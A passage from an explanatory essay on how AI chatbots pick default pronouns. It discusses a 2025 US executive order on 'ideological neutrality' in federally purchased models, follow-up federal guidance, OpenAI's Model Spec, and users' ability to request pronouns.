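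The US government has applied a version of this objection to its own purchases. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), treats incorporating concepts such as "transgenderism" into AI as part of "diversity, equity, and inclusion". It criticizes a model for asserting that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

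The order does not mention singular "they", and its application to a default pronoun is open to argument. An official could treat a hidden instruction to prefer "they" as an ideological judgment. But the truth-seeking principle requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, which counts against stating that Alex is a woman. A developer can meet the disclosure requirement by publishing a system prompt or specification. The emphasis on intention may also be hard to apply. For example, OLMo 3 became more likely to write about women as training went on, and the gender balance of its fine-tuning text does not explain the change.

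The order covers only federal purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to others, but it gives developers a financial reason to take it into account. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that companies could risk their contracts by violating the guidance. A May 2026 letter from the Department of Energy (2026) describes the two principles as rules that agencies must enforce when they buy language models.

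OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its goals are to make models useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers, and to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. These goals can conflict over Alex's pronoun. A non-binary user, a federal agency and a novelist may need different defaults, and any choice may damage the company's reputation with someone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a public framework, part of an effort to build AI that more people can understand and help shape. Publishing a rule about pronouns would at least let people see and debate it.

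Users can already avoid much of the dispute by asking for "they", "he or she" or no pronouns. The executive order allows judgments that users prompt, and newer models usually follow a clear request. The disagreement is mainly over what a chatbot should write for the many people who never state a preference.
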